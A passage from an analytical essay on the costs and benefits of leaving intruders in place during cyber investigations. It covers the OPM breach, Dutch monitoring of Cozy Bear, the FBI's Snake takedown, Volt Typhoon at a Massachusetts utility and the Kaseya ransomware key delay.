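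Cummings also said that nobody in the intelligence community had detected the attackers. The FBI and the National Security Agency were already helping OPM in the spring of 2014, and X2 got past them too. The majority wrote that X1's breach should have set off a "multi-agency national security alarm", but bringing in more agencies would not have made up for the missing logs.

OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, disagreed with many aspects of the committee's report. In her reply, *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM* (Cobert, 2016), she said the committee's report did not fully reflect "where this agency stands today" and listed improvements, including a second proof of identity at login and a new head of information security. She also welcomed the committee's recognition of the agency's swift response. She said little about 2014, and the majority had said OPM should have taken most of the measures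 she listed earlier than it did.

On this evidence, weak security explains much more of the loss than the decision to watch X1 does. But that decision is harder to defend because OPM could not monitor its network well.

### Watching an intruder on a network with blind spots

Investigators who leave an intruder in place assume that they can see the whole intrusion. At OPM, they could judge how close X1 was to the background files, and they expelled X1 when it got too close. They had not detected X2, which went on to cause most of the loss, so their estimate of the possible loss did not account for it.

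More time would not necessarily have corrected the mistake. Watching a known intruder reveals more about that intruder, but another month of watching will not show what happened in a part of the network that has no logs. The lack of alarms there can also reassure people when it should worry them. Even Stoll's staff at Berkeley saw only the sessions that passed through their own laboratory.

OPM waited 68 days and still missed a back door, which weakens one of the main arguments for delay, that defenders need time to find every back door before they close any. A quick eviction has the same flaw, because defenders can't remove what they haven't found. Poor visibility by itself is therefore a weak argument for speed and a stronger one for measures that work against any intruder, such as asking every user for a second proof of identity or isolating the most valuable database.

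The majority similarly recommended "zero trust", in which an organisation treats all traffic on its network as a threat until its staff have authorised it, and logs everything. A defender who did this would depend less on knowing how many intruders there were.

Such measures can interfere with watching an intruder, who may notice them. If OPM had suddenly demanded identity cards from everyone in April 2014, X1 might have suspected something. But the agency could have explained the change innocently, because it was years late in meeting a government-wide requirement to do so. No public evidence shows that OPM delayed the change to protect the operation.

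Somebody also has to judge how much the exposed data is worth to the other side. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads US counterintelligence, may have been best placed to do that. The Intercept (2015) reported that when Senator Ron Wyden asked what the center had done to help OPM, its director, William Evanina, replied that its duties under the law did not include identifying weaknesses in agencies' computer systems or recommending how to secure them. OPM was responsible for protecting the files, but it was a personnel agency with little experience of foreign spies.

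The most damaging error may have come after the eviction. OPM was confident that the Big Bang had worked, but it had good reason to believe only that X1 had lost the access its investigators knew about. X2 had not yet touched the background files, and a new search for unfamiliar software in June might have found X2 before it did.

### What the silence cost

OPM told the public nothing about X1 until 9 July 2014, when The New York Times broke the story. The agency emailed its employees the same day, according to Tripwire. Until 27 May it had a good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would have tipped off X1, but that reason does not explain its silence over the next 43 days.

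When OPM responded to the press reports, it acknowledged that material had left its network but did not say that the material concerned the background-investigation systems. It also said that no personal information had been taken, but the majority staff later found that the stolen material included the names and partial Social Security numbers of certain contractors. At the time of OPM's response, X2 had been copying the background files for about a week without OPM's knowledge. Seymour publicly discussed the theft of the documents in April 2015, a week after the agency found X2.

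Earlier notice would have done little for the millions of people whose records OPM held. They could not withdraw those records, and X2 had not copied them before July. As with the postal workers, credit monitoring would have offered little protection against espionage.

A confidential warning from OPM could have helped its contractors. If KeyPoint had known in March that an intruder was after background investigations, it could have changed its employees' passwords and searched its own machines before 7 May. The warning might not have kept X2 out, but it would have reached the people whose credentials X2 later used, with little loss of secrecy. The Democratic members concluded that the government needed stronger contract requirements for sharing information with such companies.

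A frank public statement in July might also have led Congress or outside experts to ask whether anyone else was on the network. It would probably have come too late to protect the background files, but early enough to protect the personnel records and fingerprints, which X2 stole over the following eight months.

The risk of alerting X2 would have been a weak reason not to make such a statement, because the press had already reported the breach. X2 stayed in the network, registered another address, opmlearning.org, on 29 July to control its malware, and kept copying files into August. The intruders may have concluded from the coverage that OPM had found only X1.

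After finding X2, OPM announced the theft of the personnel records on 4 June 2015 and that of the background files on 9 July. In December the Department of Defense completed the first round of notices to the 21.5 million people whose background files were taken, according to the House Oversight Committee. That was about 16 months after X2 finished copying the files, and nobody at OPM knew of the theft for roughly half of that time.

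## Watching the hackers' own systems: Cozy Bear and Snake

At the Postal Service and OPM, investigators watched from inside the victim's network, so they could keep learning only while the intruder stayed connected. An intelligence service can avoid this limit by breaking into the hackers' own computers. It can then see whom they are preparing to attack and keep watching after a victim evicts them. It may also see attacks on networks that keep poor logs, as OPM's did.

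This kind of secrecy can still harm victims. Whenever a victim acts on a warning, the hackers may wonder how the victim knew. An intelligence service that has spent months getting into the hackers' network may therefore prefer to let some attacks succeed.

### Dutch spies in Cozy Bear's network

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) entered the network of a university building near Red Square in Moscow. The building housed Cozy Bear, a Russian group that had been attacking governments and companies since 2010. The newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur revealed the operation in January 2018.

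According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, about ten hackers usually worked there. A security camera in the corridor recorded everyone who entered their room, and the Dutch gained access to the camera too. Analysts compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies and concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group. The faces were much better evidence than investigators had at OPM, where they had to infer who the intruders were from their malware and methods, which other groups can copy.

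That November, the Dutch saw the group use officials' stolen passwords to enter the US State Department's unclassified network. They told the National Security Agency (NSA) liaison officer at the American embassy in The Hague, who alerted the agencies at home. For about 24 hours, NSA and FBI teams cut the links between the malware in the department and the servers controlling it, while the Russians kept setting up new links. The Dutch told the Americans where the servers were, and the NSA opened a direct line to AIVD headquarters to get the information faster.

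Blocking an intruder's servers early can mean losing sight of him, but at the State Department the defenders could see the hackers preparing replacements. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, said "we were able to see them teeing up new things to do", according to a Washington Post report excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. The department also shut down its unclassified email for a weekend, supposedly for maintenance. A former official told the Post that this was a cover story to keep the Russians from realising that the government was about to try to remove them.

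Max Smeets, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, pointed out that the Dutch unit had legal authority to spy on foreign networks but not to disrupt them, according to Intel Today's *Dutch Intel Agency Witnessed 2016 DNC Attack by Russian Hackers* (2018). It could therefore watch Cozy Bear and warn others, but not lawfully shut down the group's servers.

### How much the warnings prevented

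According to de Volkskrant, before the Americans drove the hackers out of the State Department, the hackers sent a deceptive email to someone at the White House. He typed his password into a fake web page, and the hackers used it to enter the White House network. They reached servers holding President Obama's email, but not the servers that handled messages from his personal BlackBerry. The Dutch alerted the Americans to this intrusion too.

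The order of events is uncertain. In *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Hodgson, Shokh and Balk (2022) put the State Department break-in before October 2014. They write that the White House noticed suspicious activity in early to mid-October and removed the hackers from its email system at the end of the month. If those dates are right, a Dutch warning in November could have helped the State Department remove the hackers but came too late to prevent either break-in. They also cite press reports that the hackers were still in the State Department's network in April 2015, so the 24-hour battle may not have removed them for good.

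In 2015 the Dutch watched Cozy Bear break into the Democratic Party's network and take thousands of emails and documents. They warned the Americans again, but months passed before anyone in Washington understood the warning, according to de Volkskrant. This left the party as exposed as if someone had asked it to leave the hackers in place, because a confidential warning protects a victim only if it reaches people who understand it and can act.

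The Dutch also had a blind spot, because a second Russian group, Fancy Bear, had broken into the Democratic National Committee too. *Dutch Spies Caught Russian Hackers on Tape*, by Satter and Corder for the Associated Press, reported that Fancy Bear had targeted all but one of the about two dozen officials whose emails appeared publicly before the 2016 election. The security company CrowdStrike thought the two groups worked independently, so the Dutch could have seen everything Cozy Bear did and still have missed the hackers behind the leaks. OPM had a similar problem when it missed X2 while watching X1.

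### What rests on anonymous sources

Only part of this story is on the record. Ledgett described the 24-hour battle at a public event in March 2017 without naming the attackers' country or the agency they had attacked. He said it happened in 2015, but the NSA corrected the year to 2014 and declined to discuss anything else, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017).

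Former American officials, speaking anonymously, told the Washington Post in 2017 that an allied service had hacked both the Russians' computers and their cameras. De Volkskrant identified the ally as the Netherlands and added details about the building, the dates and the later warnings, citing six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The two accounts support each other but may not be independent, since some of the same Americans could have spoken to both newspapers.

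The AIVD had no comment, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald, and the Dutch interior minister declined to address the story. Prime Minister Mark Rutte gave no details but told reporters he was "immensely proud" of the unit's success, which comes close to confirming the story. Peter Koop, a Dutch writer on signals intelligence, told Intel Today that he found it credible because he thought the reporters were experienced and well connected, and because American media had already reported that a European ally had helped identify the hackers.

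### How the access ended and what publicity cost

The Dutch had access for between one and two and a half years, but had lost it by the time de Volkskrant published its story. The newspaper explained that hacking groups often change their methods and that even a new firewall can lock a spy out. Smeets suggested that earlier revelations in the Washington Post had "perhaps" alerted the Russians.

His suggestion is conjecture, and the dates only partly fit. The access began in the summer of 2014 and lasted no more than two and a half years, so it would have ended by about the beginning of 2017. The Post's report on the cameras appeared in April 2017, too late to have ended the access. Its report on the Democratic Party hack appeared in June 2016, early enough to have made the Russians more careful, though it is harder to see why that would have led them to the Dutch.

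The Dutch therefore did not lose a working source when the 2018 reports came out. But the Russians learned from the reports which service had been watching, from which building and through what kind of camera. The SVR could have used this to check its other offices and work out what the Dutch had seen. Any such damage would be hard for outsiders to detect.

The earlier American leaks did better-documented harm. Dutch officials were angry that American officials had told reporters about a "western ally" with access to the hackers, and some felt betrayed. According to de Volkskrant, the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, became much more cautious about sharing intelligence. This caution could directly hurt future victims, because the State Department had benefited from the Dutch operation only through what the Dutch chose to share.

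The Dutch government, by contrast, gained from the publicity, which suggests that a government may have its own reasons to reveal an operation. Rutte used it to stress the importance of a new law on large-scale tapping of internet traffic, weeks before a referendum on the law. Smeets called the operation "a very welcome PR success" in The Monkey Cage's *The Netherlands just revealed its cyber capacity. So what does that mean* (2018). In Liberties' *Dutch Government Uses Security Service News Story for Political Gain*, PILP, a Dutch public-interest litigation group, praised the spies and the journalists but objected to the government's use of the story.

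The Dutch services have since also used publicity deliberately. In September 2024, hackers stole the work contact details of Dutch police officers. The services investigated, and in May 2025 they publicly identified a previously unknown Russian group, which they named Laundry Bear, according to The Record's *Dutch intelligence unmasks previously unknown Russian hacking group 'Laundry Bear'*. The announcement alerted the group, but it also allowed other organisations to look for it.

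### How the FBI learned to read Snake

Snake is malware that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) began developing in late 2003 and first used in about 2004. Its operators belonged to a unit of the FSB's Center 16 that security researchers call Turla. The US government and its allies investigated Snake and related tools for almost 20 years before disabling it in May 2023. By then Turla had used it on hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries.

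Most of what is public about the investigation comes from Taylor Forry, the FBI special agent who applied for the warrant to disable Snake. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant*, Forry (2023) swore that the government had monitored FSB officers using Snake from a known facility in Ryazan, south-east of Moscow. In that respect the operation resembled the Dutch one. But the FBI did much of its work on infected computers belonging to other people, so the Snake case combines both ways of watching.

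Turla used most of the infected computers as relays. It sent stolen documents from one to the next until they reached Russia, so a foreign ministry checking its connections might see only traffic to a computer in the United States. Each copy of Snake kept a file with the addresses of other infected computers, typically four, and the codes it needed to contact them. When data arrived at an infected computer, Snake inspected it before any other program could. If the first packet contained the right code, Snake intercepted the rest of the message. Otherwise it let the data through. Ordinary security software looks for traffic at unexpected entry points, but Snake used the same ones as legitimate programs.

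The FBI followed these connections from victim to victim. In about 2016, in a file on one infected computer, agents found an address that belonged to an organisation Forry calls Victim-A. Victim-A let them scan its computers in San Jose, California, and then monitor the infected ones. In 2018 the traffic led them to Victim-B in Syracuse, New York, and from there, in January 2020, to a cloud server that Victim-C was renting. Traffic from Victim-A and Victim-B also led to Victim-D in South Carolina. The other three also agreed to monitoring.

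Not every victim let the FBI monitor its computers. Victim-E allowed a scan after the FBI warned it in about 2017 but refused monitoring, and the FBI saw Snake traffic to its computers again in 2021 and 2022. Victim-G refused to cooperate at all. The FBI saw traffic to a computer belonging to Victim-F in 2020 and 2021 but notified the organisation only in about 2022, after the organisation had closed and thrown the computer away.

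Turla's mistakes helped the FBI decode what it collected. Snake disguised its messages as ordinary web browsing, but each contained an eight-byte label that changed in a predictable way. From two or three packets, the FBI could tell that Snake was running at both ends of the connection.

FBI and CISA's *Hunting Russian Intelligence "Snake" Malware* (2023), a joint advisory with other agencies, describes further errors. Two copies of Snake set up a shared secret key by a standard method that is secure only with a very large prime number. Snake's developers used a prime of only 128 bits, which is too short. In what looked like rushed deployments, operators also left function names and developers' comments in the code, which made it easier for analysts to work out what each part did.

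### How Perseus made Snake disable itself

With this knowledge the FBI built a tool called Perseus, which impersonates Snake's operators. Perseus sends a suspected computer a seemingly ordinary request for a web page, along with the code that a copy of Snake on that computer would check for. A clean web server returns the page, while an infected one replies in a way that only Snake does.

To disable Snake, Perseus completes the login, sets up an encrypted connection and sends commands that the FSB's developers had built into the malware. These commands stop Snake and overwrite parts it needs to run. Forry said the FBI had tested the method extensively and found that it did not harm the computer. A computer without Snake would ignore the commands, because only Snake could decode them.

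On 4 May 2023 a magistrate judge in New York authorised the FBI to use Perseus on eight computers in five states. The FBI planned the takedown, Operation Medusa, for about 8 May, when other governments would act against infected computers in their own countries. Forry explained that they had to act together because, if Turla noticed somebody disabling individual copies, it could damage the remaining computers, or study the FBI's method and change Snake to resist it. The FBI also had too few Snake specialists to visit every site at once.

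Forry asked the court for permission to delay notifying the computers' owners for up to 30 days, but expected to need much less time. This request for secrecy was narrower than the one investigators made at the Postal Service. It had a deadline and a specific purpose, and the FBI would remove the malware before the owners heard about it.

The owners may already have waited longer than that, though. On 3 March, 66 days before the planned takedown, the FBI had used Perseus to confirm infections on four of the eight computers. Forry said that the FBI would notify the owners after the operation and did not say whether any of them already knew. Some may have known, since two of the four computers were in Columbia, South Carolina, where the FBI had been monitoring Victim-D's computers with its consent.

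### What the takedown achieved

Victims had struggled to remove Snake on their own. Turla often installed a keylogger alongside Snake and used the captured passwords to return after a clean-up. The advisory also reports that when an infected system stopped responding, the FSB re-infected it within days. A government that removed Snake one computer at a time might therefore have done little except warn Turla.

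The takedown disabled Snake on many computers at once, and the agencies published enough technical detail for other organisations to find it. This gave up the agencies' advantage, since the FSB could now read how they had recognised its traffic. The timing was sensible because the FBI had already used what it knew to disable the network.

The effect on Turla was more limited. The Justice Department cautioned that the operation had not patched any weaknesses or searched the victims' networks for other hacking tools, and that Turla could still use stolen passwords to get back in. The FSB also had other malware it had developed from Snake or modelled on it. Matthew Olsen, then the assistant attorney general for national security, said of the FSB's 20 years of spying with Snake that it "ends today", which was at best true only of Snake.

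### What the years of watching cost

While the FBI was learning to decrypt Snake's traffic, Turla was using Snake to spy on American allies. Between about 2015 and 2017, the FBI decrypted traffic between a relay in the United States and the foreign ministry of a NATO country. It saw Turla trying to copy a large number of documents that the hackers believed were internal to the United Nations and NATO. Between about 2017 and 2020, it saw what looked like bulk theft from the government of another NATO country.

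Forry's wording leaves open whether the hackers got what they wanted. Someone could have blocked the transfers or planted false documents, although Forry does not claim anyone did. But the advisory says the FSB used Snake to take sensitive diplomatic documents from a victim in a NATO country, so at least some of the losses were real.

Forry does not say whether the FBI warned the two governments. A government that received a confidential warning could have moved its sensitive documents elsewhere, or agreed to leave Turla connected so that both countries could learn more. If the FBI said nothing, it let an ally lose secrets for years without giving it the choice that Victim-A had. Victim-A could consent to monitoring of its own computers, but not on behalf of a foreign ministry whose documents were passing through them.

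The organisations that agreed to monitoring ran a risk too. Turla used its keylogger even on computers that served mainly as relays, so it could steal the passwords of people who worked there. Forry does not describe what the FBI told these organisations about the risk or did to limit it.

Still, not all 20 years were avoidable delay. The FBI needed several years to build tools that could recognise and decode Snake's traffic, and the FSB kept changing the malware. The delay that needs defending began when the FBI could first disable Snake on a large scale, but Forry does not give that date. The tests of the eight American computers show only that Perseus could identify infected machines by March 2023.

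When companies published reports on Snake, the FSB responded by making it harder to detect. This supports the FBI's decision to keep its methods secret until it could act on them. But it does not justify failing to warn an allied government that was losing documents, since a confidential warning would have been much less risky than a public report.

### Whether takedowns and charges change behaviour

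A takedown would be worth more if it also persuaded a government to spy less. In 2021, Hodgson and colleagues used published accounts and interviews with former officials to look for such effects in three Russian and two Chinese espionage campaigns against the US government, from the late 1990s to the OPM breach. They concluded that American responses had little effect on the attackers' behaviour, except after OPM.

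In the earliest campaign, Moonlight Maze, intruders copied data from several US agencies. FBI agents travelled to Moscow in April 1999 to ask for help, and the intrusions stopped briefly. Two months after the trip, a military team detected another intrusion, with code that was harder to break. Some researchers believe the hackers behind Moonlight Maze later became Turla. If they are right, the group had recovered from exposure long before it built Snake.

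In October 2008 the NSA found a program called Agent.btz, which researchers have also linked to Turla, on the Pentagon's classified networks. The agency let the program spread and contact its controllers long enough to learn how to disable it, which made some officials uncomfortable. Former officials knew of no successful theft of classified data. The incident helped persuade the Pentagon to create Cyber Command, which runs its operations on computer networks, but Hodgson and colleagues saw no appreciable effect on Russian spying. They also saw none after the 2014 intrusions at the State Department and the White House, although the government later imposed sanctions on individuals.

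OPM was an unusual exception. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2015, American officials told China they were considering sanctions over its widespread espionage. China wanted to avoid an embarrassing summit, and the two governments agreed not to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Economic espionage against the United States and its partners fell markedly in the following months, but Chinese activity has increased since 2016. The agreement did not cover spying on government systems, so it would not have prohibited the theft from OPM.

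The study is limited evidence about takedowns because it covers only five campaigns, most of the responses it describes were diplomatic or defensive, and the Snake takedown came later. Nobody can know how Russia or China would have behaved if the United States had done nothing. Hodgson and colleagues still think that doing nothing is worse, because the lack of a response seems to have emboldened both countries. They recommend making stolen information less useful, such as by planting false documents among the real ones.

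A takedown can be worthwhile even if it deters nobody. It interrupts the spying and makes the hackers spend time and money replacing what they lost, as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon did after the FBI acted against a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) it used. How much this helps depends on how quickly the hackers recover and whether their victims use the time to change passwords and fix the weaknesses that let them in.

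Criminal charges work differently because they threaten individuals. They can restrict where a hacker travels, and an arrest may remove a skilled person from the group. But when West Germany prosecuted the Berkeley intruder and his associates, they received suspended sentences, and FSB officers working in Ryazan are much harder to arrest. When the Justice Department announced the Snake takedown, it named no suspects and reported no arrests.

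In a gain/loss assessment, investigators should therefore give little weight to the hope that a takedown or an indictment will make a foreign government stop spying. They have better reason to expect that it will interrupt the spying temporarily and that what they learn will help other victims. Both benefits shrink while investigators wait, because the intruder may change his tools before anyone acts.

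## A Massachusetts utility asked to stay exposed in 2023

The intruders at the Postal Service and OPM wanted information. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, has broken into American power, water, transport and communications organisations, and US agencies believe it wants to be able to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denies hacking critical infrastructure. If the agencies are right, investigators who leave this group in place risk an outage or unsafe water as well as the loss of more files.

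The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, has described its experience as such a victim. It supplies electricity to Littleton and neighbouring Boxborough, and water to Littleton's roughly 10,000 residents. It generates no power and is not part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that moves power between regions.

### The call and the month that followed

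On Friday, 17 November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI phoned Nick Lawler, the utility's general manager. He said that Volt Typhoon had breached about 200 critical infrastructure organisations, including Lawler's, and asked him to click a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler thought it sounded like a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. He took the caller's name and rang the local FBI office, but still had doubts until agents from the FBI and CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, arrived on Monday.

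A later article by the American Public Power Association placed all 200 victims in New England, which would imply many more nationwide. Other accounts do not limit the figure to one region. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reports that US officials have said any total is probably an underestimate.

The utility was better prepared than most because it had begun installing sensors a month or two earlier on its operational technology, the devices that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. Dragos, the security company that supplied the sensors, sped up the work after the FBI's call. Dragos says in its own case study that it saw the intruder using file-sharing connections and remote desktop sessions to move between machines close to the operational technology. The Record reported that the intruder had been in the network since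 February and was looking for operating procedures and data on the layout of the grid.

Homeland Security officials wanted to keep watching him to learn more about the group's strategy and tactics. This left the utility's networks vulnerable for about a month longer, according to the American Public Power Association.

Some accounts of how long the intruder went unnoticed seem to include that month. *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller* (Miller, 2025) told a congressional commission that the group had stayed undetected for more than 300 days. But the FBI called 289 days after 1 February, so investigators probably knew about the intruder for the last part of those 300 days.

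### What an intruder without malware can teach

The intruder got in through a weakness in the firewall, which filters traffic between the network and the internet. According to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, he then stole login credentials and posed as an employee, without installing malware. Security specialists call this "living off the land" because the intruder uses administrative programs already on the victim's machines.

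The FBI could search for Snake because Snake was a particular program. Volt Typhoon leaves few programs of its own to search for, since it often runs Microsoft's and logs in with the passwords of real staff. Defenders have to recognise it by its sequence of actions, and they need examples of those sequences to learn from.

*PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, published by CISA, NSA and FBI in February 2024, describes some of the group's methods, drawing on the agencies' work at several victims. The group studies an organisation's staff before breaking in, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. Once inside, it searches the login records of chosen users. It also tries to steal the database of scrambled passwords on the domain controller, the server that checks users' identities. Windows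 locks that file while the server is running, so the group takes a snapshot of the whole disk, as a backup program would, and copies the database from the snapshot. It then probably works out the passwords on its own computers.

An administrator might have an innocent reason for any one of these steps, but is unlikely to take all of them in that order. Watching live also lets investigators record the group's traffic elsewhere, which can preserve evidence that the group would otherwise erase by deleting selected log entries.

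At one victim, the group probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it did so twice in nine months. It kept its access up to date and did little else, which is partly why the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing for sabotage. Littleton fits this pattern less well because the intruder also copied operating procedures and grid layouts there, although a saboteur would want those.

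The same quietness limits what investigators can learn in a month of watching, because an intruder who comes back after nine months may do nothing during that month. They would learn more by watching many victims at once, but it is not public how many of the 200 agreed to be watched. They also learned some of the group's methods from command histories and disk records, which they could have copied before evicting the group.

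Investigators have not published what they learned at Littleton. The February advisory came out within about two months of the monitoring and may draw on it, but it does not name the victims.

### The weak points and the rebuilding

The utility had three main weaknesses at the time, and each made the others worse. An outside security provider had not finished installing a patch for the firewall. The network was "flat", meaning anyone with an administrator's credentials could reach all of it. Staff did not regularly change the passwords for key systems, so a stolen password could keep working for a long time.

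In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, Lawler called the firewall flaw a zero-day, meaning that attackers exploited it before the maker had a fix. This is consistent with an unfinished patch if the maker released the fix after the intruder got in. The fix would not have removed him by then, because he had passwords.

A late firewall patch would have looked routine. Changing every important password or dividing the network would have protected the utility much better but would have been harder to disguise. As a compromise, the utility could have disconnected its water plant's remote controls, called it maintenance, and had staff run the plant by hand. It is not publicly known whether anyone considered this.

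CBS News described the utility as "secure from danger" while investigators watched. That is hard to reconcile with the American Public Power Association's account, and "vulnerable" seems more accurate. Both descriptions have some basis, because the intruder did not control the water plant or the electrical equipment but was close to those systems, on a network with few internal barriers. At another victim, according to CISA, NSA and FBI, the group had moved into one control system and was in a position to reach a second. Littleton's sensors might have shown the intruder making the same move, but they could not have stopped him.

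Responders used Dragos's findings to remove the intruder. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help and isolated the key parts from one another. Boston 25 News put the cost at more than $50,000. CISA later tested the new defences by trying to break in.

Dragos says that the intruder took no sensitive customer data and that the new network design removed any advantage he had gained. The second claim is reasonable for stolen passwords and knowledge of the old network, but less convincing for the grid layout, which a new computer network does not change.

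### What local secrecy still protected

Microsoft and US officials had publicly named Volt Typhoon in May 2023, according to The Record's *The FBI's Brett Leatherman gives the latest 'Typhoon' forecast*. When the FBI called Lawler six months later, Volt Typhoon already knew that the United States was looking for it and understood some of the group's methods.

The group may not have known which break-ins investigators had found. An announcement from Littleton would have revealed one of them. The group could then have looked for other targets that shared something with Littleton, such as the same make of firewall or the same relay, and changed its access to them before investigators arrived. There were about 200 known victims, so this risk was a good reason for Littleton to stay quiet for some weeks.

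The reason weakened during the month. On 11 December, *Chinese hackers targeted Texas power grid, Hawaii water utility, other critical infrastructure* (Huber, 2023) reported on several other targets, including a West Coast port and a pipeline. Investigators were probably still watching Littleton then. Anyone in the group who read the American press had reason to check all the group's footholds, even if Littleton said nothing.

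The secrecy was not complete, either. As soon as the agents left his office, Lawler telephoned the American Public Power Association's head of grid security to ask how serious the attack was. His call confidentially warned someone who knew many other utilities and could help them.

The utility could speak publicly about the intrusion by March 2025, about 15 months after the monitoring ended, but Dragos was still withholding details because of continuing law enforcement operations. By then, the February 2024 advisory had given other utilities the technical lessons, but not the example of a small town that had thought it was an unlikely target. Investigators may not be the only reason such examples are scarce, as CBS News found no other utility willing to talk about being hacked by China.

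### The KV botnet and its relatives

Like Turla with Snake, Volt Typhoon hid its location by relaying traffic through hijacked devices, in this case home and small-office routers. One network of these routers, the KV botnet, included old Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer updated.

The FBI obtained a court order and removed the botnet's malware from hundreds of routers, according to Foley & Lardner's *U.S. Federal Bureau of Investigation Shuts Down Chinese Hackers Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*. The FBI's director announced the operation in January 2024, but *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) dates the disruption to December 2023, when investigators were probably still watching Littleton or had just finished.

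No public source says that Littleton contributed to the takedown or delayed evicting the intruders because of it. A connection is possible, since investigators at a victim can see which routers an intruder connects from, and a sudden eviction might have warned the group before the FBI acted. But officials reportedly said they wanted the delay so they could study the group's methods. The FBI also did not need Littleton to find the botnet, because Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of a telecommunications company, had been tracking part of it since 2022 and exposed it publicly in December 2023.

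The FBI said the botnet was only part of the group's operation, according to Fortune (2024). The botnet's main cluster of routers, which carried data, became largely defunct after the takedown and the publicity. A sister cluster called JDY survived and grew from about 650 devices in January 2024, by Black Lotus Labs' count, to more than 1,500 by June 2026, most of them in the United States. JDY had consisted entirely of two Cisco models, but now includes equipment from many other makers.

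This does not mean that the KV botnet has recovered, because JDY is used for a different purpose, scanning the internet for vulnerable equipment and reporting what it finds. Black Lotus Labs thinks it probably serves several Chinese groups. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and related organisations, so small utilities do not seem to be its main targets, but its speed still puts them at risk. JDY stepped up its scans for equipment made by Fortinet, whose products include firewalls, right after a new flaw in that equipment was disclosed, which leaves little time for a utility whose provider is slow to install patches.

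Volt Typhoon has also kept using hijacked devices. CISA and agencies in several other countries warned about this in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). If the month at Littleton did help the takedown, it helped only to interrupt the group, and the rebuilt network gave the town more lasting protection.

### Who gained and who would have borne an outage

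CBS News reported that investigators watched with Lawler's permission. He had more choice than the Postal Service, whose inspector general told it to take no action, but he could judge only part of what he was agreeing to.

He could find out how long the town's stored water would last, whether staff could run the plant by hand and, with Dragos's help, where the intruder had been. But he could not independently estimate how likely China was to act that month or how much investigators would learn, so he had to rely on the officials who wanted the utility to stay exposed. A few days earlier, he had been unable to tell whether the FBI's call was genuine.

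He also needed their help, because the utility had nobody who could design a new network. CISA provided experts free of charge. Nothing suggests that this help depended on his consent, but a manager in that position might find it hard to refuse.

Agreeing to stay exposed was probably reasonable given what was known at the time. Volt Typhoon appeared to be waiting for a crisis, so sabotage was unlikely in any one quiet month. But an intruder who controlled the water system could have poisoned the supply, according to CBS News. Even a simple shutdown burdens local staff first. When hackers disabled the controls in Braham, Minnesota, in 2026, the town's well and treatment plant went offline, and operators had to draw on the water tower and keep the supply safe by hand (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 2026).

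A crisis would also have put many victims in danger at once. The federal specialists who could visit Littleton in November might have received 200 calls for help on the same day. Investigators who plan to evict an intruder when the danger rises need enough people to do it at every victim simultaneously. The danger at Littleton also depended on events in Asia that neither the investigators nor Lawler controlled.

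Most of the benefit from watching the group went to federal agencies, which learned about it, and to other utilities, which could use what the agencies published. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most serving fewer than 10,000 people, according to Uren, so even a modest lesson could help many towns. Littleton got expert help, but it could have had that without the extra month of exposure.

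Residents would have suffered most from an outage, but they did not know they were at risk. The utility reports to an elected board (Littleton Light and Water Departments' *Board of Commissioners Meeting Minutes*, 2025), which could have weighed the request on their behalf. It is not publicly known whether Lawler consulted the board in 2023. Telling a handful of commissioners in confidence would have added little risk of a leak. Federal officials could also have offered a fixed end date, someone on call at all hours to disconnect the water controls, and money towards the rebuilding.

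## Ransomware keys held back and handed out: Kaseya and Hive

REvil and Hive were criminal gangs, not state spies. Both used ransomware to encrypt their victims' files, then offered to sell them the decryption keys. The FBI secretly obtained keys from both gangs. In 2021 it withheld one from REvil's victims for almost three weeks, but in 2022 and 2023 it gave keys to Hive's victims for months while its agents remained undetected in the gang's systems.

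These cases help in judging the secrecy around espionage because the harm to third parties is easier to measure. A business locked out of its files can count the days it could not trade and any ransom it paid, whereas nobody can put a figure on Littleton's extra month of exposure, in which no known damage occurred.

### Nineteen days without the Kaseya key

On 2 July 2021, REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, a Florida company whose software lets technicians manage computers remotely. The attack directly hit 54 customers, most of them service providers that look after other organisations' computers. It spread through them to between 800 and 1,500 businesses worldwide, according to a letter to the FBI from the leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2021). The victims included schools and hospitals.

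The FBI got into REvil's servers and obtained a key that could unlock all these victims' files. CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*, which summarised a Washington Post investigation, reported that the FBI gave Kaseya the key on 21 July, 19 days after the attack. The FBI had waited because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the gang. But REvil's platform went offline in mid-July without any action by the US government, so the operation never took place.

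The FBI then kept the key for about another week. The risk of tipping off REvil was a weaker reason for secrecy by then, although the FBI may have expected the gang to return, as it did in September. CPO Magazine pointed out that REvil's disappearance also left some victims worse off, because they could no longer buy a key.

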